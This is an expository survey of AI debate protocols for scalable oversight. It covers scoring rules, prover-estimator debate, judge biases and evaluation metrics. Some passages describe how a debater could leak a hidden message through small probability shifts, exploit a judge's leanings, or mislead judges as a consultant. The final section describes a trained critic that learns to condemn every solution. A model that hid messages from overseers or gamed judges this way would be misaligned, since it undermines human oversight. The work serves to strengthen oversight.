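A yes/no debate can give the user more than a yes or no. In an example from Garrabrant, the question is whether the user should eat whatever the debater thinks the user should eat for dinner. The debater on the "yes" side names a dish, such as potatoes, and defends it, while the opponent argues against it. If "yes" wins, the user knows what to eat. A choice among 1,000 dishes carries about ten bits of information, although the judge's verdict carries only one.

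The person who replied to Garrabrant was unsure whether this fits the rule that a snapshot of the questioner determines a question's meaning, but thought it would work as long as "you" referred to only one debater. If "you" could mean either debater, and one favors potatoes and the other fish, the question has two meanings.

The reply expressed few reservations about this rule for questions that debaters write during a debate, but more about applying it to the user's original question. That question always seems to come down to "What should I do?", and it is unclear whether its meaning can include things the user didn't know when asking.

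The dinner question also lacks much of what made yes/no questions attractive. The two sides are no longer symmetric, because the "yes" debater chooses the claim to defend and the "no" debater has to attack it. A capable debater will nearly always choose a good dish, so "yes" will nearly always be right. A judge who notices this may stop listening to objections, which would bring back the bias towards the first answer that assigning sides was meant to remove. If "no" wins, the user has ruled out one dish, such as potatoes, but still doesn't know what to eat.

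The "yes" debater may also name the dish that is easiest to defend rather than the one it thinks best. The opponent could check this by asking a snapshot of that debater from before the debate which dish it favored, though the answer would be the name of a dish, not a yes or no.

### Two given options or an open proposal

Recent experiments differ in whether someone supplies the possible answers. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a setup in which a human judge must answer a two-choice question. Kenton and colleagues instead had the proposer write its own solution, and their critic could win without supplying the right answer. Like the dinner question, their setup combines an open answer with a yes/no verdict.

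Judges' accuracy is easy to interpret in experiments with two given options. If the experimenters know the right option and assign the sides at random, a judge who guesses is right half the time. But the result depends on how plausible the wrong option is, because an obviously bad one makes any protocol look good. Such experiments also can't show whether a debater would have found the right answer without being given it.

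With open proposals, experimenters can measure how often the model's own answers are right, but the judge's accuracy is harder to interpret. If three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is right 75% of the time. A verdict of "incorrect" also leaves the right answer unknown.

A verdict of "incorrect" can also leave the reason unclear. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it, because the model might cite theorems that don't exist. The precaution is sensible, but "incorrect" may then mean either that the final answer is wrong or that the model hasn't justified it.

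*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that much of what critics contribute in such debates may also be a single bit. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and most of the gain for a judge reading the debates came from the critic's opening stance. The judge may simply have done better by learning the opinion of a better classifier. If so, we can infer little from the result about questions where "correct" has no clear meaning. The paper warns against extending its findings to less clear-cut subjects without further tests.

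So the problems in these experiments had definite answers, even though the proposals were open. There is no definite answer to whether a plan for a large irrigation system is correct, because it may suit farmers upstream and harm those downstream. A judge who can only call the plan correct or incorrect can't record that difference.

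## Asking for probabilities instead of yes or no

Probabilities can record mixed evidence that a yes/no answer hides. Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a careful reader thinks each one is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others. If the reader can answer only yes or no, they will say "yes" to every step and the argument will seem sound. But the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

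Probabilities have weaknesses too. An answer of 0.5 to "Are viruses alive?" could mean that the debater doesn't know, or that the question has no definite answer. A debater could also say 0.5 every time without reading the questions, so the protocol has to ensure that debaters gain nothing by doing this.

### What a constant forecast costs

Forecasters deal with constant answers by using scoring rules, which compare a stated probability with what turned out to be true. A common one is squared error, also called the Brier score. If the forecaster says *p*, and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the cost is (*y* − *p*)². Always saying 0.5 costs 0.25 every time. A forecaster who says 0.9 about claims that are true 90% of the time pays much less on average:

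0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

More generally, if a claim is true with probability *q*, the average cost of saying *p* is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so it does best by honestly reporting *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The plain distance between *p* and *y* is not a proper rule. When *q* is 0.9, the average penalty under that rule is 0.18 for saying 0.9 but only 0.10 for saying 1, which encourages the forecaster to go back to answering yes or no.

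A constant forecast can still score well under a proper scoring rule. If 80% of the answers are "yes", always saying 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.16. A second forecaster might face evenly split questions and correctly say 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the rest. The average penalty is again 0.16, but only the second forecaster can tell likely claims from unlikely ones. Comparing each score with that of the best constant forecast on the same questions separates the two. The first forecaster does no better than that baseline, while the second has a penalty of 0.16 instead of 0.25. Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction for agreement on unrelated questions works in a similar way.

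Computing the squared error also requires someone to find out whether the claim was true, which the judge in a debate usually can't do.

### A judge who gives two probabilities

The protocol could instead ask the judge for probabilities, as in the rule Kosoy proposed under Demski's post. The judge assigns a probability to each answer, and each debater's score is the probability of its own answer minus that of the other answer.

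This reward reflects how close the debate was. If the judge's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the first debater earns 0.02 instead of the full reward for a win. A slight change in the judge's opinion changes the reward only slightly, whereas under a win-or-lose rule it could reverse the result.

But the judge isn't rewarded for accuracy, and a judge who always gives both answers a probability of 0.5 teaches the debaters nothing. Vague answers can also win. For the list that adds up to 64, the judge might give "64" a probability of 0.9 and "more than 10" a probability of 1, so the debater with the useless answer gets a reward of 0.1. Assigning sides on a yes/no question prevents this, because exactly one answer is true and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

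### Stating the probability of the next step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which one side states probabilities and the judge checks at most one of them. The design is for computations with steps that depend on human judgement. People may disagree about those steps, so a written transcript may have no single correct entry for Bob to compare with Alice's.

In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to find studies, leave out those with clear flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyze those trials. Alice claims that carrying out the plan gives "yes" with probability at least two thirds, and Bob disputes this. They go through the computation one entry at a time.

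1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the entries so far. For example, she might say there is a 0.75 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a copy of Alice. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the entry is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
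4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate.
5. If Bob stops it, the judge puts that question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her probability, and Bob wins if it isn't.
6. If Bob never stops the debate, the final entry decides it.

Neither side can control the draw in step 2, because the sum is random as long as either number is. Giving a constant answer fails if Bob is paying attention. If Alice always says 0.5, Bob can wait for a question on which 95% of people would agree and stop the debate there.

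If Alice's claim is true, she can win at least 60% of debates by playing honestly. If it is false, an honest Bob can limit her to 40%. The majority verdict of 101 debates would then be right about 98% of the time.

The theorem requires that small errors don't add up too much. If no human-judgement probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than *K* times that amount. The protocol reduces the judge's work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

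The number of human answers needed depends on *K*, not on the length of the computation. When *K* is 1, the paper's constants allow Alice an error of less than 1/600, and the judge still needs about 20 million answers to check one step. The constants are meant for a proof, and any practical version would need a much looser check.

### Sending a message through small errors

Any tolerance lets Alice choose among several acceptable probabilities, and she can use that choice to pass on the unrelated information that Holland and colleagues warn about. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

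In the model, Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if her hidden message is "yes" or subtracts it if the message is "no". The judge can get the message without seeing these probabilities, because the entries come out "yes" slightly too often or too rarely, like tosses of a biased coin. The bias becomes clearer as the debate goes on.

Holland and colleagues prove that Alice's chance of winning barely changes if the shift Δ in each probability is less than a quarter of the judge's tolerance. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the whole message is out. With the strict tolerance of 1/600, this would take millions of steps, ignoring constant factors. If a looser check let her shift each probability by 0.05, about 400 steps would be enough. A looser check needs fewer human answers, but it also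 makes it easier to leak information.

One proposal is to let Bob also object to Alice's average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging exposes a steady shift because honest errors tend to cancel out. With a wide enough window, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of debates on a true claim, while an Alice with a steady shift wins less than 1%. However, checking the whole window takes the judge more work.

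The defense covers only the strategy studied. Alice could raise her probabilities on odd steps and lower them on even ones to mean "yes", and do the reverse to mean "no". Her average error would be close to zero either way. The result about leaked information also assumes that every step is uncertain.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The 2023 protocols work only if Alice can write out the whole computation. For longer arguments, the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

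*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors, which can take far longer. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from the test that one range must contain the smaller prime, but neither knows which. If Bob has to challenge one range, he will pick the wrong one nine times out of ten.

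### Betting against the estimator

In prover-estimator debate, Bob (the estimator) gives probabilities, and Alice (the prover) has to find an error in them. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. The steps below describe the July 2026 version of the protocol, with one level of subclaims and a stability parameter ρ (explained below) of 4. "Yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability. If the result matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/16.
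2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out what answer it implies.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns a quarter of the implied answer minus Bob's first probability. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount. "About right" earns nothing.
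5. Alice picks one subclaim and again says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. The judge decides the subclaim, and she earns the full difference in the same way.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. With more levels, steps 2 to 4 repeat for the subclaim Alice picks, and each stage counts ρ times as much as the one before.

Alice is in effect betting against Bob's probabilities. If Bob says 0.9 about a claim that Alice knows to be true 60% of the time, betting "too high" earns her 0.3 points on average. If he says 0.6, neither bet gains her anything on average. Bob therefore only has to avoid errors that Alice can detect, even if he doesn't know the answer. If he always said 0.5, he would lose half a point, before weighting, whenever Alice knew the answer.

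In the prime example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges. He then gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are consistent because every combination he considers possible implies that the number isn't prime. Suppose the judge can check one range. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks has no factor 90% of the time, and neither bet gains anything on average. She earns nothing by lying, but would have earned 1/16 by saying that the number isn't prime.

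The revised protocol also uses something like a snapshot. At the last level, it gets the evidence for the remaining subclaim from a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate, so Alice can't tailor her evidence to the path the debate took.

In general, an honest Alice with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, where *d* is the number of levels. If her answers are right on a share *s* of questions, Bob can limit her to about *s* times that amount. This brings back the base-rate problem, because if 80% of the answers are "yes", always saying "yes" can earn up to 80% of the honest reward. With ρ at 4 and three levels, honesty then earns only about 0.0008 more per debate, while the final bet can change the reward by as much as 1. Detecting such a small advantage would take a great many training debates.

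### Which true arguments survive

Bob might also try to cast doubt on a true answer. The parameter ρ limits how much doubt he can create by raising small doubts about the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong.

In the earlier example of a claim that needs support from most papers and has it from two thirds, ρ is 4. To deny the claim completely, Bob has to doubt at least one supporting paper by 0.25 or more. Alice bets on that paper and gains at least 0.25, more than the 1/16 she loses from Bob's denial.

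But if the claim depends on 100 steps that must all be right, Bob can deny it while giving each step a probability of 0.99. Alice's best bet then earns only 0.01, so she loses out even though her argument is correct. Raising ρ to 100 would fix this, but the reward for honesty would shrink so much that the protocol would be no better than checking steps at random.

Buhl and colleagues note that when an argument isn't stable, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one. This is safer, but the protocol would be much less useful if many important questions lacked stable arguments. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three authors who joined later found and fixed the error.

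The guarantee for Bob also has practical limits. The paper's bound on his work grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, so it is about a billion for ten subclaims and far too large to be practical for a vote among 99 papers. A good strategy for Bob provably exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds such a strategy without those answers.

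Barnes made a more basic objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol. She was impressed by the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked for a way to tell honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't provide one. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change people's views about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and said he hoped to see more experiments with people.

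Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the prime example, she could pick the range with the factor, say that 0.9 is too high, and earn 0.9. Irving replied that the debaters must have similar abilities, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. The protocol may therefore fail if Alice is a stronger model or can hide what she knows.

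### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in these roles, using multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started from the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to reduce its squared error, but updated the prover only after every fifth batch so that the estimator could adapt to it.

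Neither model clearly improved. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its squared error kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with each other, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level even though it could read the passage.

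Guan and Hou conclude that the models collapsed into uninformative play and that the cause is structural, not just a matter of scale. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The smallest prover barely changed during training, so it doesn't seem to have learned any strategy, uninformative or otherwise. The models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's decisions were noisy. No test included a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol can deal with obfuscated arguments.

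The scoring of invalid answers would matter in any such experiment. In the comparison without training, a few debates seemed to have a perfect squared error of zero because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability. A training rule with the same fault would reward an estimator for not answering.

### Random checks of yes/no answers

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol uses yes/no answers again. In the earlier example, Bob picked among the supporting papers with equal probability. When some subclaims matter more than others, he has to pick the subclaims with different probabilities.

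Suppose a contract protects the buyer if the seller had authority to sign it and at least one of two guarantors can pay. Alice concludes that the buyer is protected, based on three subclaims: the seller had authority, the first guarantor can pay, and the second guarantor can pay. If her conclusion is false, either the seller had no authority or neither guarantor can pay. Bob gives the first subclaim a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of ½ each, so that the false subclaims weigh at least 1 in total whenever the conclusion is false. All the weights add up to 2, so he examines the seller's authority with probability ½ and each guarantor with probability ¼. If the conclusion is false, he therefore has at least an even chance of examining a false subclaim.

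For larger arguments, Bob solves a standard optimization problem to find the weights with the smallest total. That total is the ρ of prover-estimator debate. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once, as she did when she relied on 50 of 99 papers. Otherwise, the debate continues on the subclaim that Bob picks, until the judge decides the last one.

Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw, because Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together. If her original answer is false, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. This bound holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees Bob's success only on average across questions.

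Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. With three levels and a ρ of 4 at each, any method that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 answers from the judge. Their protocol catches a false claim 90% of the time when it is repeated 147 times, with one answer each time. The number of answers needed rises quickly for more fragile arguments, and six levels with a ρ of 10 would take on the order of a million. An argument with 100 essential steps is still as fragile as before.

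This protocol also assumes that the judge has one fixed, correct answer to every final question. If three quarters of people see a flaw in a caffeine study, Alice can answer 0.75 in the 2023 protocol, but in this one she has to answer yes or no. Judges' mistakes are a serious problem because Alice loses if Bob catches her in even one run. If the judge wrongly rejected an honest Alice in 1% of runs, she would lose about 77% of the time over 147 runs. Allowing her a few losses would help only a little, because Bob may catch a dishonest Alice in as few as 1.6% of runs.

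## Judges that lean towards a side, an order or a verdict

A judge leans when it tends to decide one way for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Some judges favor the answer listed first, some favor the last speaker, and some call nearly every solution correct. A debater on the favored side wins more often without arguing any better. Leans are one source of the predictable errors that debaters can exploit.

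Suppose a judge follows the arguments in 40% of debates and decides those correctly. In the rest, the judge sides with whoever spoke last. If the honest debater always speaks first, it wins only 40% of its debates, and a liar who speaks last has no reason to become honest. If a coin toss decides the order, the honest debater also wins half of the other 60%, for a total of 70%, even though the judge is no better than before.

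A coin toss can't remove a judge's lean towards "correct" or "incorrect" in the same way. The proposer always argues for "correct" and the critic for "incorrect", so they can't swap places.

### The answer listed first

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4-Base, a model without the usual training to follow instructions, always chose answer A. Such a judge is right every time if a test always lists the correct answer first, but only half the time if the test lists it second for half the questions. This danger is realistic, because Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that whenever Khan's team used only one order, the correct answer came first.

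In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, two copies of a model debated a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could quote from the story, but the judge couldn't read it. The judge read each transcript twice, the second time with the debaters swapped, so a judge who always chose A would pick each debater once and the lean would cancel out. With this precaution, AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%.

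Swapping the answers removes the advantage of being listed first, but it doesn't show which answer is right. If the verdict changes with the order, the judge hasn't really chosen between them. The judge's confidence doesn't always reveal this problem, since GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident even when swapping the answers reversed its decision.

Judging everything twice, once in each order, also doubles the computation needed for judging. Kenton and colleagues tested whether this was worthwhile on nine sets of questions in reading, mathematics, logic and other subjects. Their judges often favored one position, and more so in debate than in consultancy or when answering alone. But using both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy and only slightly reduced the variation, so they concluded that randomizing which answer came first was enough. In training, randomizing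 the order keeps a debater from benefiting from the lean, although each individual reward still depends partly on chance.

Debaters can exploit some other judge biases regardless of order. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer arguments, so a debater could gain an advantage by writing more. They therefore set strict word limits and gave debates and consultancies the same total length.

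### The last word

When debaters take turns, nobody can answer the last speaker. The usual remedy is to have both write at once, seeing only what the other wrote in earlier rounds, so that neither final statement gets a reply.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this remedy only for opening statements. After those, the debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team, and they argued about stories the judge hadn't read. The judge saw each round's speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write. Otherwise, a judge could have identified the dishonest debater from the delay, and the experiment would have overstated how much the arguments helped. If a judge used that clue in training, dishonest debaters would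 mostly learn to answer faster.

Judges in these debates were right 84% of the time, against 74% with a single human consultant. In the debates, 8% of the wrong verdicts came from judges who switched sides and then ended the debate before anyone could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring another round after a switch.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, compared debaters taking turns with debaters writing simultaneously. Four models debated 145 questions of opinion or morals, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each pair of models held 290 turn-taking debates, and a judge unaffected by speaking order would choose the second speaker in about 145 of them. In five of the six pairings,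 the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

The second speakers' wins may partly reflect the sides they defended rather than the speaking order. The first speaker always chose its side, and the second took the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and models often switched to that judge's supposed view. But the actual judge had no instructions to hold those views, so the second speaker may often have ended up with the side that language models, including the judge, tend to prefer. The judge also chose the same side of a question in 86% of its debates on average, whichever models were arguing.

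Other experiments don't show a consistent advantage for the last speaker. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates where the debaters took turns and debates where they wrote at the same time. That doesn't rule out a lean towards the last speaker, though. If a judge is right 90% of the time when the honest side speaks last and 70% when it speaks first, the average is 80%, the same as for a judge who ignores the order and is right 80% of the time.

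In Liu and colleagues' study of manipulative arguments, human judges leaned the other way, towards the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 cases without deliberate manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. With these judges, debate would have looked very effective if the true side had always spoken first, and harmful if it had always spoken second. Because the direction of the lean varies, randomizing the order is safer than giving one side a fixed place to compensate for it.

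When debaters write at the same time, the order of their texts can also be swapped. If the second speaker replies to the first within the same round, the reversed conversation makes no sense, and a new debate with the roles exchanged is needed instead.

### Accepting almost everything

Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 80% of the 100 at random, without checking any. On average, the judge accepts 72 of the 90 correct solutions and rejects two of the ten incorrect ones, so 74 verdicts are right. A second judge checks the solutions, accepting 70% of the correct ones and rejecting 80% of the incorrect ones. That judge gets 63 plus 8, or 71, verdicts right.

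| | Accepts 80% of everything | Checks the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 80% | 70% |
| Incorrect solutions rejected | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy when 90% are correct | 74% | 71% |
| Accuracy when 50% are correct | 50% | 75% |

The judge that checks nothing scores better on the first test because most of the solutions are correct. Training on its verdicts would be useless, since they reward wrong solutions as often as right ones.

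One countermeasure is to have the consultant argue for the right and wrong answers equally often. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time, and Khan and colleagues ran each consultancy once for each answer. A judge who always believes the consultant is then right only half the time. But this also makes consultancy easy for debate to beat, because a consultancy judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time, while a debate judge always hears both.

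Balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions also requires someone to know the right answers. Experimenters know them, but a developer training on questions that nobody can check does not. Yes/no questions with randomly assigned sides avoid this problem.

Another countermeasure is to report accuracy separately for cases where the consultant argues for the correct answer and cases where it argues for an incorrect one. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could recognize a clumsy lie but never had equally clear proof that a consultant was honest. The overall accuracies, 74% with human consultants and 80%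 with GPT-4, hide the fact that judges were too trusting of the human consultants and too suspicious of GPT-4.

The distinction matters even more when the AI chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues estimated what happens in that case by looking only at consultancies where the model was assigned the answer it preferred. The model preferred the right answer on 88% of the reading questions. Judges mostly believed it whether it was right or wrong, and because it was usually right, they were more accurate on these questions with a consultant than with a debate. Debate made judges somewhat less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose consultancy and then reward the model for wrong answers that judges believed.

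### When a critic helps

Later work kept the freedom to choose but gave the critic the same freedom. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Most of the solutions were correct, and consultancy made judges more likely to accept them, so accuracy could have rewarded judges for accepting almost everything. The paper instead uses macro-F1. For each category, correct and incorrect solutions, it calculates

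F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *e*)

where *c* is the number of right verdicts in that category and *e* is the total number of wrong verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. In the example above, the judge who checks nothing scores about 0.49, and the one who checks scores about 0.58. A judge who rejects nothing gets zero for the category of incorrect solutions, however few of them there are.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models. The three were Qwen3.5-122B with a smaller Qwen judge on programming problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each with a weaker judge from the same family, on visual logic puzzles. For these pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones. Without arguments, the judge paired with Opus leaned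 the opposite way and rejected too many correct solutions. The largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of these. Debate can therefore correct either lean when the critic is free to agree. A critic that must always object pushes the judge towards rejection.

Debate had no significant effect for the other two pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and a weaker Qwen pair. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The judges also seemed to check less when they had a critic. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarized what the critic had written.

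*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same research, added mathematics problems. A researcher objected in the comments that macro-F1 itself favors judges who divide their verdicts evenly. This is true even of judges who guess at random. If half the solutions are correct, such a judge scores 0.50 by accepting half of them and about 0.40 by accepting 90%.

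The authors replied by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. For the stronger Qwen pair on programming, the difference in acceptance rates between debate and consultancy accounted for only about one point of a 14-point gap. They also used Youden's *J*, which avoids the problem:

*J* = share of correct solutions accepted + share of incorrect solutions rejected − 1

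A judge who ignores the solutions scores zero on average, whatever share they accept. The judge who accepts 80% of solutions gets 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0, and the one who checks gets 0.5. Debate still beat consultancy on this measure in all five settings where macro-F1 had shown a gain.

Debate can score higher than consultancy without helping the judge. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it read only the solution. The consultant's arguments lowered the judge's score, while debate left it almost unchanged. For the stronger Qwen pair, debate did help, raising the score from 0.641 with the solution alone to 0.690.

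A good critic can also make a judge lean towards the critic's verdict. The stronger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right about a program and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the difference may arise because critics fail on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was largely repeating the critic's opinion. Repeating it is useful while the critic is honest and better than the judge, but much less safe if training rewards the critic for winning.

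### Judges who already believe one side

A judge's existing beliefs can also favor one side, and a debater who knows them can take advantage. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models choosing a side rarely abandoned their usual opinion when they had no description of the judge, but switched much more often when given a description of a judge with the opposite view. Assigning sides prevents debaters from picking the answer the judge already likes, but it doesn't stop the judge from favoring that answer.

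In their October 2026 comparison of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues kept the judges' beliefs hidden from the debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote their arguments at the same time, and the experimenters swapped the order of the arguments. The debates covered 100 subtopics within ten scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one, so a protocol couldn't look good by strengthening what most judges already believed.

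The study included 507 people across five experiments. The basic debate improved human judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing because that group had only about 90 judges. The result is good evidence that debate corrected mistaken judges, but weaker evidence that people can judge such debates reliably.

AI judges started with much higher accuracy, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The experimenters then used prompts to give the judges correct or false general beliefs. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy before and after each protocol.

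| Belief in the prompt | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

Average accuracy across both groups barely changed after debate, falling from 52.3% to 50.8%. But debate moved each group slightly further towards the belief in its prompt. Consultancy moved both groups away from the beliefs in their prompts, correcting some mistaken judges and misleading more of those who had been right.

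Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Its accuracy when given a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate. The results also depend on an awkward prompt, which told judges to answer from the given viewpoint but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its mind may have been unconvinced, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from the given viewpoint.

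Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A majority vote can't correct a false belief that most of the judges share. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain, and seven copies did no better than three.

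### How much a protocol favors the truth

Judge accuracy measures how often the judge is right. For training, it is more useful to know whether an AI scores higher by arguing for the truth. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) proposed measuring this directly with the agent score difference.

They run the same protocol twice on a question with two possible answers. In the first run, an AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability *p*(true). In the second run, the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability *p*(false). The agent score difference is

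log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first run and the false answer 0.6 in the second, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. A judge who always gives 0.8 to the answer the AI argues for gets a difference of zero, regardless of how many answers in the test are correct.

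Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use an extreme case to contrast the agent score difference with accuracy. Suppose the AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose a side on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be more than 90% accurate while providing no supervision. The agent score difference would be zero, because the judge would have believed a lie just as readily.

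The two measures are equivalent when identical debaters write their arguments at the same time. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater the experimenter is scoring, so *p*(false) is 1 − *p*(true). In consultancy the measures can differ greatly. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.4 to a true answer after hearing it defended, but only 0.2 to a false answer after hearing that defended, a consultant scores higher by defending the true answer, even though the judge thinks it is probably wrong.

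The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, where GPT-4o-mini judged arguments from stronger models, some of which had calculators. They replaced the logarithms with squared-error scores, which can differ by at most 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge's own opinion, with no arguments | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
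| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate favoured the truth slightly more than the judge's unaided opinion did. Letting the judge question a consultant did far worse, apparently because the consultant had more chances to mislead the judge. Whether the debaters took turns or wrote simultaneously made no significant difference. These experiments were small and used one judge model, so the ranking may not hold for harder questions or better judges.

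The measure also relies on models that are prompted to argue for a false answer, and these may lie less skillfully than a model that has learned to win. An average can also hide a rare but serious failure, such as a type of question on which the false answer reliably earns a higher score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at the questions with the lowest score differences, since a trained debater could learn to exploit them.

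## Fixed responses that debaters learn in training

In most experiments so far, debaters argued as their prompts told them to and never learned which arguments won. An experiment published in July 2026 trained both debaters on the judge's decisions. The solutions under debate became more accurate, but one debater learned to condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly believed it.

### A critic that condemns everything

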